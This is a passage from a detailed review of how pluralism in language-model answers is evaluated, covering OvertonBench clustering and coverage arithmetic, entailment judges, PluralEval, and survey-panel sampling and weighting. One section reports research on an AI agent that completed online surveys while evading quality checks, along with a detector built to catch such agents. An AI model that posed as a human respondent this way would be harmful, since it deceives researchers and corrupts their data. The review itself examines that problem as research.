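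As a partly independent check, the researchers then scored the finished answers from 0 to 100 with an entailment model. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 47.2. The untrained version averaged 21.0 when simply asked for analysis, and the much larger GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2 when asked for several perspectives. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the answers of three smaller trained models averaged under 350 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-OSS averaged 897 and scored lower.

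The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less convincing. GPT-5.4's prompt suggested viewpoints such as historical, technical and economic ones, while the reference views describe values, rights and duties, so it may have lost points for following its instructions. On the 60 OvertonBench questions, where a language model judged whether answers included participants' views, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.44 to 0.43.

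The paper also reports that the trained Qwen3-8B's entailment score exceeded 0.33 in 78.1% of test situations. This percentage is easy to misread as the share of views covered.

The researchers repeated the test with two other entailment models. The table compares the trained Qwen2.5-3B with their own version of the system from *Modular Pluralism*, on situations with five and with ten reference views.

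| Entailment model | Trained model, 5 views | *Modular Pluralism*, 5 views | Trained model, 10 views | *Modular Pluralism*, 10 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.6 | 42.7 | 42.3 | 37.2 |
| RoBERTa | 43.1 | 31.4 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 71.6 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 43.0 |

With five views, the trained model's score ranges from 43 to 72 depending on which entailment model is used to score the answers, so the scores don't measure coverage in absolute terms. The order of the two systems is more stable but not fixed. Despite the paper's claim that its models consistently outperform *Modular Pluralism* on these tests, two of its three trained models scored slightly lower with RoBERTa and ten views.

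### Breaking Reddit comments into single opinions

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their reference views from comments people had written on Reddit. Their framework, PluralEval, splits each comment into single opinions, so that "he should apologise, but his sister started it" becomes two. It then groups opinions that mean the same and summarises each group. A language model judges whether an answer includes each summarised opinion, and the researchers calculate both precision and recall. They applied the framework to about 1,200 discussions from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts.

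Their main finding is that models present a narrower range of views after the user reveals a belief. Text matching is well suited to testing this because the researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without the user's belief, using the same reference views and the same judge, so many of the judge's errors should affect both scores about equally.

When a peer reviewer asked how reliable the matches were, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 pairs, balanced between classes. The judge's labels matched theirs 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had labeled as a match an opinion that was on the same topic as the reference view but subtly different from it.

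A 20% error rate can distort recall a lot if the errors are all in one direction. Suppose the judge had accepted 50 of the 100 sampled pairs and rejected the other 50, and all 20 disagreements were false matches. Then only 30 of the 50 accepted matches would be right, and a measured recall of 0.60 would correspond to a true recall of 0.36.

Mundada and colleagues reply that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with every model. That would follow if the leniency helped all models equally, but a model that writes vaguely gives the judge more near misses to accept than one that states each position precisely.

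Another reviewer pointed out that PluralEval counts the views covered across several answers to the same question, but a user normally sees only one answer. The score can be high even if each answer gives only one side.

### How well can models recognise an opinion?

In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models read opinions and didn't score the coverage of the models' answers. The results are still useful because a text-matching judge depends on the same skill. They collected 762 arguments for and against 100 claims from Kialo, a debate website where users arrange short arguments by side. They then used GPT-4o to expand each argument into five passages of about 100 words each, in the style of Reddit comments.

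In one task, people and models read a passage and picked the argument it was based on from all the arguments on the topic (about eight on average). People got 90.6% right, the best model 85.4%, and GPT-4o, which had written the passages, 74.8%. The best model chose an argument from the correct side 95% of the time, so in about two thirds of its errors it picked the wrong argument from the correct side. For example, the argument that trophy hunting pays for conservation was easy to confuse with the argument that it benefits local communities.

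Such confusions matter a lot for Overton coverage, where the reference set may contain several views from the same side, but not when researchers only want to know whether an answer gives both sides. The task was also easier than judging coverage in one respect, because the correct argument was always on the list, whereas a coverage judge must also recognise when a view is absent.

In a second task, models counted the different opinions in a text. The best model was exactly right 36.2% of the time, and people were exactly right 44.0% of the time. The most common error on the hardest texts was to treat two phrasings of the same opinion as two opinions. If a judge makes this mistake while listing the statements in an answer, it will count a repetitive answer as covering more viewpoints than it does.

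The third task was to decide which side a mixed text mostly supported. Nie and colleagues found 34 texts that every model got wrong, and 20 of these conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Balanced and Overton answers often contain such concessions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but even the people in the study were wrong 14.4% of the time.

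### What does a match leave out?

An answer can include a view and still treat it badly. "Although some people worry about their rights, the evidence favours stricter laws" mentions the argument from rights only in a subordinate clause. A matcher that counts any mention would score this the same as a full paragraph explaining why people hold the view. The wording can also be unfair, as when an answer accurately states that some people oppose all gun laws but describes them as "clinging" to their weapons.

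A judge's instructions can account for some of this. In the adapted OvertonBench test, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* told the judge to give 3 out of 5 if the matching perspective was diluted or buried, and at least 4 only if it was clear and prominent. This is better than a yes or no, but the judge still has to guess how much prominence is enough for the people who hold the view.

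None of the checks above compared individual matches with ratings from people who held the views in question. The two people who checked PluralEval's matches judged whether texts had the same meaning, and the paraphrase test had known correct answers. One of PluralEval's reviewers objected that nobody had shown that human readers see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that readers would need to know all the views in a discussion before they could judge its coverage, and left the problem to future work.

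Researchers could avoid that difficulty by asking each person only about their own view. OvertonBench already contains much of the data they would need, since its participants wrote down their opinions and then rated how well they felt each of eight answers represented their views. A matcher could decide whether each answer contains each participant's written opinion, and researchers could compare its decisions with the ratings. If the matcher found someone's opinion in an answer that the person rated 2, either the match was wrong or the answer had presented the opinion badly. Reading a sample of such cases would show which was more common.

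## Where does the list of views come from, and how stable is it?

An answer's coverage depends as much on the list of views it is measured against as on the answer itself. A reply to the gun control question that gives four views covers two thirds of a list of six and one third of a list of twelve. No complete list of reasonable views on guns exists, so researchers build one from votes, comments, polls or a model's suggestions. OvertonBench builds its lists from people's votes, which avoids some of the problems with the alternatives. But many of the views on its lists each belong to only one participant, and on some questions these views determine most of the score.

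### What each kind of list leaves out

An opinion poll estimates how many people choose each answer option. It usually has only a few options, and as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, respondents can't select a viewpoint that nobody offered them. The PARETO study's question on guns had two options. Someone who wants tighter background checks but no bans on weapons has to pick one, and her reasons go unrecorded.

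A fixed list of values, such as the one behind the tests of *Modular Pluralism*, records reasons, but only one type. "A handgun ban wouldn't work because criminals ignore it" is a prediction about consequences, so a list of values, rights and duties may leave it out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also object that the list behind those tests focuses on moral dilemmas and doesn't come from data on real people's opinions.

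Political questionnaires are another kind of fixed list. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They had 27 models write essays on the statements while playing eight extreme characters, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. The share of the two-dimensional map that each model's positions spanned ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

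Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call this area the model's Overton window. It describes the positions a model will argue for when told to, which is different from the views the public accepts or the views in a single answer. The fixed statements make models easy to compare, but opinions that don't fit on the two axes are left out. The area also doesn't show which statements a model refused to defend.

A model can write a list of views with little effort and at any length, but the list's length isn't evidence that people hold those views. The model may also overlook a view for the same reason the tested models do, in which case omitting it from their answers won't lower their scores.

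Unlike polls, debate websites offer many reasons but don't show how many people accept them. The 100 Kialo topics that Nie and colleagues collected have between 4 and 18 arguments each, with 373 in favour and 389 against in total. That near-even split reflects how the site works, and a claim that 90% of people reject could have as many arguments for it as against it. Because Kialo sorts arguments into two sides, a compromise has no obvious place. The entries are also arguments rather than positions. For example, one argument against a right to basic healthcare in the US is that it could cause a shortage of doctors, and ten people who oppose that right could each contribute a different argument.

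Reddit threads contain positions and reasons in people's own words, but only from those who chose to post. A reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. The reviewer also objected that the method mostly treats an opinion from a few comments like a much more popular one.

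Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped people who voted alike into clusters, so that neither the researchers nor a model would impose the categories. A view can still be missing because nobody in the sample wrote it down. Somebody also has to read the statements from each cluster to find out what its members believe, since the clusters are based only on votes.

### From votes to views

About 60 people answered each OvertonBench question. The clustering algorithm records each vote as 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "neutral", and leaves a blank where someone didn't vote. It adapts the Polis method, and both are versions of k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats. The OvertonBench algorithm also creates new clusters for people who are too far from every centre and merges clusters that are very similar.

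The blanks make the distances uncertain. By the end of the survey, a political question had about 70 statements, ten from the pilot study and one from each participant, but each person had to vote on only ten. The algorithm compares votes only where both exist, and it scales up the distances for people who voted less, by the square root of 70/10 (about 2.6) for someone who cast only ten votes. Two people who each voted on ten random statements out of 70 would share only one or two. Early participants had more votes in common because they had little except the pilot statements to vote on. Some people may therefore look unusual only because of which statements they saw.

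The researchers also had to choose four settings. They tried limits of 10 and 20 on the number of clusters, minimum cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 5, and three values for each of two thresholds that control when to separate people. For each question, they ran all 54 combinations from five random starting points and kept whichever of the 270 clusterings had the highest silhouette score.

A person's silhouette compares a, the average distance to the other members of their own cluster, with b, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

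s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 2 and b is 4, the silhouette is 0.5. A value near 1 means the person fits their cluster well, a value near 0 means they are on the border between clusters, and a negative value means another cluster would suit them better. The average across the 60 questions was 0.38. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reasonably describe this as moderate separation with some overlap, though the average uses the best of 270 attempts on each question.

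Choosing by silhouette may also encourage very small clusters. By the usual convention, someone alone in a cluster has a silhouette of 0. If a person with unusual votes has a silhouette of −0.2 in a large cluster, moving them to their own cluster raises their score to 0 and probably improves the scores of the people they leave behind. The search could make this move because the permitted minimum cluster sizes included one person.

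On the 15 political questions, the number of clusters ranged from 3 for trans rights to 19 for firing government workers, and six questions had more than 10. If the limit on clusters works as the researchers describe, those six counts would have been impossible under the limit of 10, so the number of "views" partly depends on a setting.

### Views that belong to one person

Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish each model's coverage and weighted coverage on every political question. They don't list the size of every cluster, but readers can calculate many of the sizes from these two figures. Here are the scores for the question on gay conversion, which had 13 clusters.

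| Models | Clusters covered | Coverage | Weighted coverage | People in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 | 2 | 0.154 | 0.820 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.836 | 51 |
| DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0.308 | 0.852 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 5 | 0.385 | 0.869 | 53 |

The last column is an inference. The only number of raters near 60 that produces all four weighted scores is 61, since 50/61 is 0.820, 51/61 is 0.836, and so on. Two clusters therefore contain 50 people together. That leaves 11 people for the other 11 clusters, so each must have one member.

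In the unweighted score, each one-person cluster counts as much as the largest cluster, which has at least 25 members. If the person in a one-person cluster rates an answer 4 or 5, the answer's coverage rises by 1/13, or 0.077. o4-mini came first on this question because it covered one more one-person cluster than the three models behind it, so its lead depended on one person's rating.

Excluding the one-person clusters would have raised all eight models' scores on gay conversion from an average of 0.25 to 1.0, because every model covered every group of two or more people. The answers missed eight to eleven individuals, whose opinions may or may not be distinct, but the published scores make it look as if the answers left out most of the debate.

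Excluding such clusters wouldn't always raise the models' scores. On the question about Russia, the four clusters that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3 covered had one member each, so without one-person clusters these models' coverage would fall from 0.5 to zero. On mass deportations, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick both covered four of 11 clusters and scored 0.364, although GPT-4.1's four clusters contained 46 of the 60 participants and Maverick's contained four.

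Weighted coverage partly solves this. On gay conversion, one person's rating changes the score by only 1/61, or 0.016, and the models' weighted scores all fall between 0.82 and 0.87. On mass deportations, weighted coverage separates GPT-4.1 (0.767) from Maverick (0.067). But it does this by giving rare views almost no weight, even ones that are real.

The same arithmetic implies that 12 of the 15 political questions had at least one one-person cluster. At least 44 of the 144 clusters on these questions had a single member, including at least 13 of the 19 on firing government workers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that tiny clusters are rare, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They don't publish a similar breakdown for the other 45 questions, where the problem may be smaller.

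### Do the clusters reflect real differences?

The main evidence for the clusters is how their members voted on each other's statements. When people voted on statements by others in their own cluster, they approved of 85% on average and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other clusters, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that the clusters capture substantive differences in perspective.

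These figures suggest that the larger clusters are meaningful. However, the 85% is an average over only the clusters with more than one person, because a lone participant has no fellow members to compare statements with. It therefore provides no support for the 44 or more one-person clusters.

The test is also partly circular, because the researchers appear to have measured approval with the same votes they used to form the clusters. An algorithm that groups people by their votes will find some agreement within groups even if the votes are random. To find out how much, the researchers could shuffle the votes, run the whole procedure again and see how far the approval rate within clusters exceeds the rate outside them. They could also form the clusters from some of the votes and measure approval with the rest.

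The 49% approval of outsiders' statements also has two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that the algorithm separated views that differ only subtly, so people could agree with parts of what other clusters wrote. But the algorithm may have divided people who hold the same view. For example, two supporters of stricter gun laws could land in different clusters because one saw, and disliked, a badly worded statement supporting them. Someone would have to read the clusters' statements to tell which explanation is right.

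### Splitting and merging views

Dividing people into too many groups changes the scores even if the answers and opinions stay the same. Suppose a gun control list has four equally weighted views: stricter laws, background checks without bans, gun ownership as a right, and enforcement of existing laws. An answer covers the first two.

| Change to the list | Views on the list | Views covered | Coverage |
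|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Split stricter laws into three versions, all covered | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Split gun ownership as a right into three versions, none covered | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Merge gun ownership as a right with enforcement | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

A researcher could therefore raise this answer's score from 0.33 to 0.67 by choosing which position to describe in detail. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the same point about systems that give each perspective equal weight, where splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence even if no one's views change.

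Splitting a view doesn't change weighted coverage if every part gets the same verdict as the whole. But when the verdict depends on whether an average rating meets a cut-off, the parts may get different verdicts. For example, a cluster of ten people might average 3.9, with five averaging 4.2 and the other five 3.6. The whole cluster doesn't count as covered. If the algorithm splits it into those two groups, the first group does, and weighted coverage on a question with 60 participants rises by 5/60, or 0.08. Merging can have a bigger effect. If a cluster of 20 people averages 4.05 and the algorithm adds one person who gave a 2, the average drops to 3.95. The cluster no longer counts as covered, and weighted coverage on the same question falls by 20/60, or 0.33.

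It is hard to decide how finely to cluster views. In an account of how the project developed, Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they wanted clusters fine enough to capture real minority views, but not so fine that majority views would split into several clusters and dominate the score.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count single points or combinations of points. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) does both with book reviews. It clusters sentences into "aspects", represents each review by the aspects it contains, and clusters the reviews into "perspectives". Suppose one reader praises a novel's plot and criticises its characters, and another does the reverse. If a model writes one review that praises both and one that criticises both, it has covered all four aspects but neither reader's combination. Many positions on contested questions are also combinations,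 such as supporting background checks for gun buyers while opposing gun bans.

### The workshop version and the full study

In their workshop version, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a much coarser list of just the three prepared stances (liberal, conservative and neutral). Each of the 100 participants answered three of the 30 questions, so about ten people rated the answers to each question, and a stance could easily have had only two or three supporters.

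o4-mini came first in that version, but in the full study DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini fifth. It would be easy to conclude that the new lists changed the winner, but most of the full study's questions were also new, and o4-mini did poorly on those. On the 15 political questions that remained, it still led. The new mix of questions explains the change at the top better than the move from stances to clusters does.

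A direct comparison would keep the questions, people and ratings the same and change only the list of views. This may be possible with the existing data, because the survey page that Poole-Dayan and colleagues reproduce also asks for the participant's stance. They could recalculate each model's coverage on the political questions using the three stances and compare it with the cluster-based score. Any difference in how the models ranked would be due to the list.

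### Who decides which views are reasonable?

Under the definition by Sorensen and colleagues, a view can count as reasonable because of either its evidence or its popularity. OvertonBench tests for neither and lists every cluster, so a view held by one person in 61 is included. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that rare views count equally as long as they are in the Overton window, but their procedure does not check whether a view is in the window.

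Requiring a minimum share of the population to hold each view would be a simple fix, but with 60 participants, a 5% threshold would keep or drop views near that level largely by chance. The threshold would be three participants, and a view held by exactly 5% of the population would have fewer than three supporters in about 42% of samples of that size. The mixed position on gun control, at about 5%, might disappear from the list if the researchers repeated the survey. Larger samples would reduce this problem, but researchers would still have to justify choosing 5% over 2% or 10%.

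The Overton window also includes views that people accept as legitimate without sharing them, so popularity is only an approximate measure of it. A gun owner may think that stricter laws are a mistake and still regard the case for them as reasonable. OvertonBench's participants voted on whether they agreed with a statement, so their votes can't show which opposing views they considered legitimate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* sets a wider target, the viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible, and adds that the result depends on who judges and how researchers handle disagreement among the judges.

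A survey could ask, "Is this a reasonable position for someone to hold?" The list would then include rare views that most people respect. But opponents in a bitter dispute may refuse to call each other's positions reasonable. If a view needed the approval of most participants, one side of the abortion debate could keep the other's position off the list. If approval from any substantial group were enough, the list would include positions that most people find indecent. So the survey would still need a rule about whose judgment counts.

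Azzopardi and Moshfeghi stress that Overton windows are descriptive and don't establish which ideas are appropriate to discuss. A descriptive list is enough for an audit of what models will write. But a benchmark that marks answers down for leaving out a view also sets a standard for what they should contain, and a poll alone can't justify that standard. For example, a popular belief could be false. Sorensen and colleagues' other criterion, evidence, is meant to help here, but none of the lists described above includes an assessment of the evidence for each entry.

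### How a list ages and travels

Several of OvertonBench's questions are about topics in the American news in 2025, such as mass deportations and the firing of government workers. Opinions on these can change quickly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that benchmarks need to keep up with these changes and that readers should treat the scores as specific to their setting.

Scores from an updated list are not comparable with scores from the old one. If coverage fell from 0.40 on a 2025 list to 0.30 on a 2027 list, either the models or public opinion could have changed. Researchers could separate the two by having the new participants rate both the old and the new answers. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored newer models automatically, they predicted how their original participants would have rated the answers. This keeps the list the same for all the models, but the list becomes more dated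 over time.

Lists may not transfer between countries either. All the OvertonBench raters lived in the United States. An American list suits the questions about gun control and about whether to take social security at 62. But people in many countries ask "Should women be mostly homemakers?", and the range of acceptable answers could differ a great deal from one country to another.

There is little research on this so far. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* sorts 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they study and the reference population they use. Four of the papers concern Overton pluralism, and all four treat their reference population as a whole, without comparing countries or subgroups. The survey suggests giving each group its own reference set. Developers would then need a policy for users whose country they don't know, and for users who want to understand a debate in another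 country.

### Testing a list

The most direct test of stability is to repeat the clustering with different people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends this kind of resampling for any groups that an algorithm infers from data. OvertonBench computes its confidence intervals by resampling questions, not people, which treats each question's clusters as fixed. But clusters can be fragile. When Blair and colleagues reclustered the voters in a Polis conversation, one comment's score changed by more than half the scale.

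For each OvertonBench question, the researchers could leave out a random fifth of the participants, repeat the whole search for settings and clusters, and recalculate every model's coverage. A few hundred repetitions would show how much the number of views and the ranking of the models vary. Leaving people out is safer than the standard bootstrap, which draws participants with replacement. If the bootstrap drew a participant whose view nobody else shared three times, the algorithm would find a cluster of three people in perfect agreement.

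On the gay conversion question, each participant in a one-person cluster would have a one-in-five chance of being left out. Even if nothing else changed, a typical repetition would have about nine of these clusters instead of 11. An answer that covered only the two larger clusters would then score 2/11, or 0.18, instead of 0.15.

Another test uses people who played no part in making the list. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* splits its human book reviews into one set for finding the clusters and another for evaluation. As *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) explains, this lets researchers compare a model's reviews with an equal number of new human reviews. If 50 new human reviews cover 80% of the list and 50 model reviews cover 40%, the model is 40 points below people, although it is 60 points below full coverage.

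Researchers can use the same idea to check whether a list of political views is complete. They could build the list from half of the participants and ask the other half to vote on statements from each cluster. If a fifth of that second group disagreed with most of the statements from every cluster, the list would be missing some of their views.

Ecologists have a related problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of the animals. Their methods use the rarest species in the sample, since many species seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. A widely used estimate of the total, due to the statistician Anne Chao, is

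observed species + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If 60 people express 12 views, four of them held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16 views. An answer that covers six views has coverage of 0.5 on the observed list, but about 0.38 if the four missing views exist and the answer leaves them out too.

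A simpler calculation, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next person will hold a view not yet on the list. The estimate is f₁ divided by the number of people, which is 4/60, or about 7%, in this example. For the gay conversion question, it is 11/61, or 18%, if both of the larger clusters have more than one member.

Chao's formula gives a much stranger result for that question. If both of the larger clusters have at least three members, f₂ is zero, and researchers need a variant that adds f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 to the observed number of views. With 11 one-person clusters, that adds 55 views to the 13 on the list, for a total of 68, which is more than the number of participants. The formula assumes that ecologists can tell species apart. If the algorithm gave some people their own cluster because of missing votes or one odd vote, those one-person "views" are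 errors that inflate the estimate.

The dataset is public, so the quickest way to find out is to read what the lone participants wrote. If several of the 11 hold the same view as the majority, the question has fewer than 13 views, and every model's coverage on it needs recalculating.

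## What do survey samples and group labels leave out?

OvertonBench's lists and ratings depend on which 60 or so people answered each question, and PARETO's scores also depend on who took part. Researchers choose who rates the answers and, separately, how to divide those people into opposed groups. They can get one choice right and the other wrong. If they divided a representative sample of Americans by hair colour, they could not tell whether people on both sides of the gun control debate endorsed an answer. Grouping participants by their views on guns would solve that problem, but if all of them were students, the results might not apply to Americans in general.

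### Who joins a paid panel?

Both studies recruited from Prolific's panel of paid volunteers. The researchers set quotas, or target numbers for certain kinds of people, and closed each quota once it was filled. In probability sampling, the pollster instead picks people at random and then tries to reach them. For example, Epoch AI (2026) polled 2,015 American adults through a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses.

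Poole-Dayan and colleagues call their targets for age, gender, ethnicity and party Census benchmarks, although the Census doesn't collect data on party. Their sample matches these targets only as a whole, not for each question. A group that makes up 12% of the population would supply about seven of the 60 raters on a typical question, but could easily supply three or twelve by chance.

Stray and colleagues set quotas only for political leaning: 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. Most of their participants were women, the average age was 40, and about 16% were students, though the racial mix was close to Census estimates. The liberal and moderate quotas filled within a few days. Conservatives were harder to find, so the researchers reopened the survey to them alone and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. The conservatives who joined late may differ from those who joined earlier,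 which would be easy to check by comparing the two groups.

Having too many liberals in the sample doesn't change an endorsement score, because each side has its own average. The score is still skewed if the liberals in the sample are unlike other liberals. Weighted coverage is affected by both problems, because each view's weight is its share of the sample. If Prolific has too many supporters of stricter gun laws, the 61% weight on their view is too high.

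Both samples are also American, so they can't show whether a balanced answer would win approval from both sides of a dispute in India or Brazil.

### What if people on the panel like AI more?

None of the quotas covered willingness to approve of AI. People learned from PARETO's consent form that they would be evaluating AI responses, and anyone who disliked the idea could close the page. In the invented example below, people who distrust AI rate an answer 0.50 on average and everyone else rates it 0.70, regardless of their politics.

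| | Conservatives who distrust AI | Liberals who distrust AI | Conservatives' score | Liberals' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Panel | 10% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The panel matches the public on party and could also match it on age, sex and ethnicity, but it still overstates approval on both sides and does not show a gap of 0.06.

The true difference could be much smaller, or reversed. Researchers could check this by asking Prolific members a question about trust in AI that a probability poll has already asked. Comparisons between answers are more reliable than the scores themselves because all eight types of answer came from AI. The finding that conservatives prefer the balanced answer to GPT's default is therefore more reliable than the finding that the two sides' scores are nearly equal.

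Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, as Epoch AI did with Census figures. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women are 51% of the population and 60% of the sample, each woman counts as 0.85 of a person and each man as about 1.23.

Weighting PARETO by demographics would probably change little, since age, sex and ethnicity made little difference to approval in the researchers' regression. Weighting by trust in AI might matter more, but it would be expensive. If sceptics were 40% of the public and 10% of the sample, each sceptic would get a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 0.67. A weighted sample is worth about

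(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted people, where w is each person's weight. That is half the original number in this case. The 93 or so people on one side who read a given type of answer on one issue would be worth about 47, and nine sceptics would supply 40% of the result. The correction would also assume that the few sceptics who take surveys about AI think like the many who don't.

### Are the participants people?

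AI-generated answers can get into survey data in two ways. A person can paste a chatbot's text into an answer box, or a program can complete the whole survey.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI-written answers in a survey of 250 Americans about drones and privacy, conducted in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. The share of participants who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone did, though a true rate of about 5% could also produce that result. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

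Pasted AI-written text would distort OvertonBench's results more than PARETO's. OvertonBench's clusters come from votes on what participants wrote, while PARETO's scores come from clicks on a rating scale, with written comments used only to help explain them. Xu and Malkin cite earlier research that found AI-written survey answers to be less diverse and more positive than human ones, so a batch of them could make OvertonBench's participants look more alike than they are.

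Researchers disagree about how much AI programs threaten online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, who also led the study of perceived slant, built an AI agent that completed surveys and evaded a broad set of quality checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

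For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a team led by Andrew Gordon, who works for Prolific, then looked for such agents in 5,200 responses from 13 samples on ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the team's detector flagged under 1% of the responses in 12 of the samples and about 16% in the one from MTurk. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. In an earlier trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

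Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. Gordon also co-wrote *Reply to Westwood* (2026) with four others, including Rothschild, who once advised Prolific. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. That seems right, but it doesn't stop a real member from handing the survey to an agent.

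Stray and colleagues used Prolific's checks for bots and AI, and removed 51 people in total, or 0.7%. They say a failed check counted against someone mainly when that person had also submitted the same comment more than once. They also removed nonsensical or off-topic comments. These rules catch careless people and crude bots, but they would miss an AI agent, which would write four different, relevant comments.

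Careless people may still be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes studies in which the researcher Litman traced low-quality answers on MTurk to accounts that probably belonged to humans. The studies ended in 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. If a tenth of PARETO's raters clicked at random, their scores would average 0.50 and pull all the results towards the middle. Without those raters, the conservatives' score for their own side's argument would rise from 0.74 to about 0.77, and their score for the other side's would stay at about 0.47. Random clicking makes answers look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain why the balanced answer did well.

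### Parties and sides can give different winners

Researchers can group raters by demographics, party, position on the issue, or votes on other people's statements. Panel providers often already have their members' demographics and party, and the same labels work for every question. Grouping by position requires asking raters about each issue, and grouping by votes requires even more data.

The choice matters most when these divisions cut across each other. Suppose equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats rate two answers about the death penalty, which 60% of the Republicans and 40% of the Democrats support. People who share a position on the death penalty rate the answers alike, whatever their party. Answer A argues for the death penalty, and answer B is a cautious compromise.

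| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Answer A wins by 0.56 to 0.55 if the endorsement score is the lower of the two parties' scores, but B wins by 0.55 to 0.40 if it is the lower of the scores from supporters and opponents of the death penalty. A appeals to both parties because each contains many supporters of the death penalty, but it doesn't appeal to opponents.

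Under these assumptions, the gap between the parties equals the gap between the sides multiplied by the difference in support between the parties. For answer A, that is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. If all Republicans supported the death penalty and all Democrats opposed it, the two gaps would be the same. The less an issue follows party lines, the more disagreement a test by party will miss. The AI companies' own tests have this weakness because they cover only liberals and conservatives.

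### How far do issues follow party lines?

Stray and colleagues examined this with principal component analysis. The method finds the line along which people's positions on the issues vary most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The first line ran from liberal to conservative, but the second captured almost as much variation. Some issues, such as labor unions and the death penalty, lay closer to the second line than to the first. Knowing that someone is liberal therefore helps less in predicting their view of unions than in predicting their views on many other issues.

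The correlations between issues are imprecise because each participant gave a position on only four of the 20 issues. Only about 235 people gave positions on any given pair, so each correlation has a margin of error of up to about ±0.13. Once the researchers had coded each position as liberal or conservative, all the correlations were positive. People who took the liberal position on one issue therefore tended to take it on the others, though some of these links were weak.

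A majority of participants also took the liberal side on some of their issues and the conservative side on others. This is weaker evidence against a single political axis than it sounds, because someone can be fairly consistent and still have one unusual opinion. If everyone took their usual side on 80% of issues, about 59% of people would still give a mixed set of four answers.

In a study of approval, even one opinion that is unusual for a person's group matters if it concerns the question being asked. A conservative who opposes the death penalty belongs with its other opponents when she rates an answer about executions. Grouping people by their position on each issue puts her there, which is the main argument for PARETO's method.

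Grouping people by their side on an issue also has problems, because the wording of the question can change which side someone is on. For student debt, Stray and colleagues list a question about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the positions they offered participants mention no amount. Someone who supports limited relief could be "for" cancelling $10,000 but "against" the version with no amount.

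Two sides may also be too few. Stray and colleagues suggest that future studies could use proportionally representative clustering to identify the sides from the data. With n people and k sides, this method guarantees representation for any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. With two sides, only groups that make up at least half of the population have that guarantee, and extending it to a 10% minority would take ten sides. A 150-word answer could hardly present ten sides, so someone still has to decide how large a group must be to be guaranteed representation.

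### How well do demographics predict judgments?

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much it helps to know someone's demographics. (Sorensen also led the roadmap that defined Overton pluralism.) They trained a small language model to predict people's ratings and varied what it knew about each person:

- nothing
- the person's demographics
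- some of the person's other ratings
- a value profile, which is a short description of the person's values that another model had inferred from those ratings

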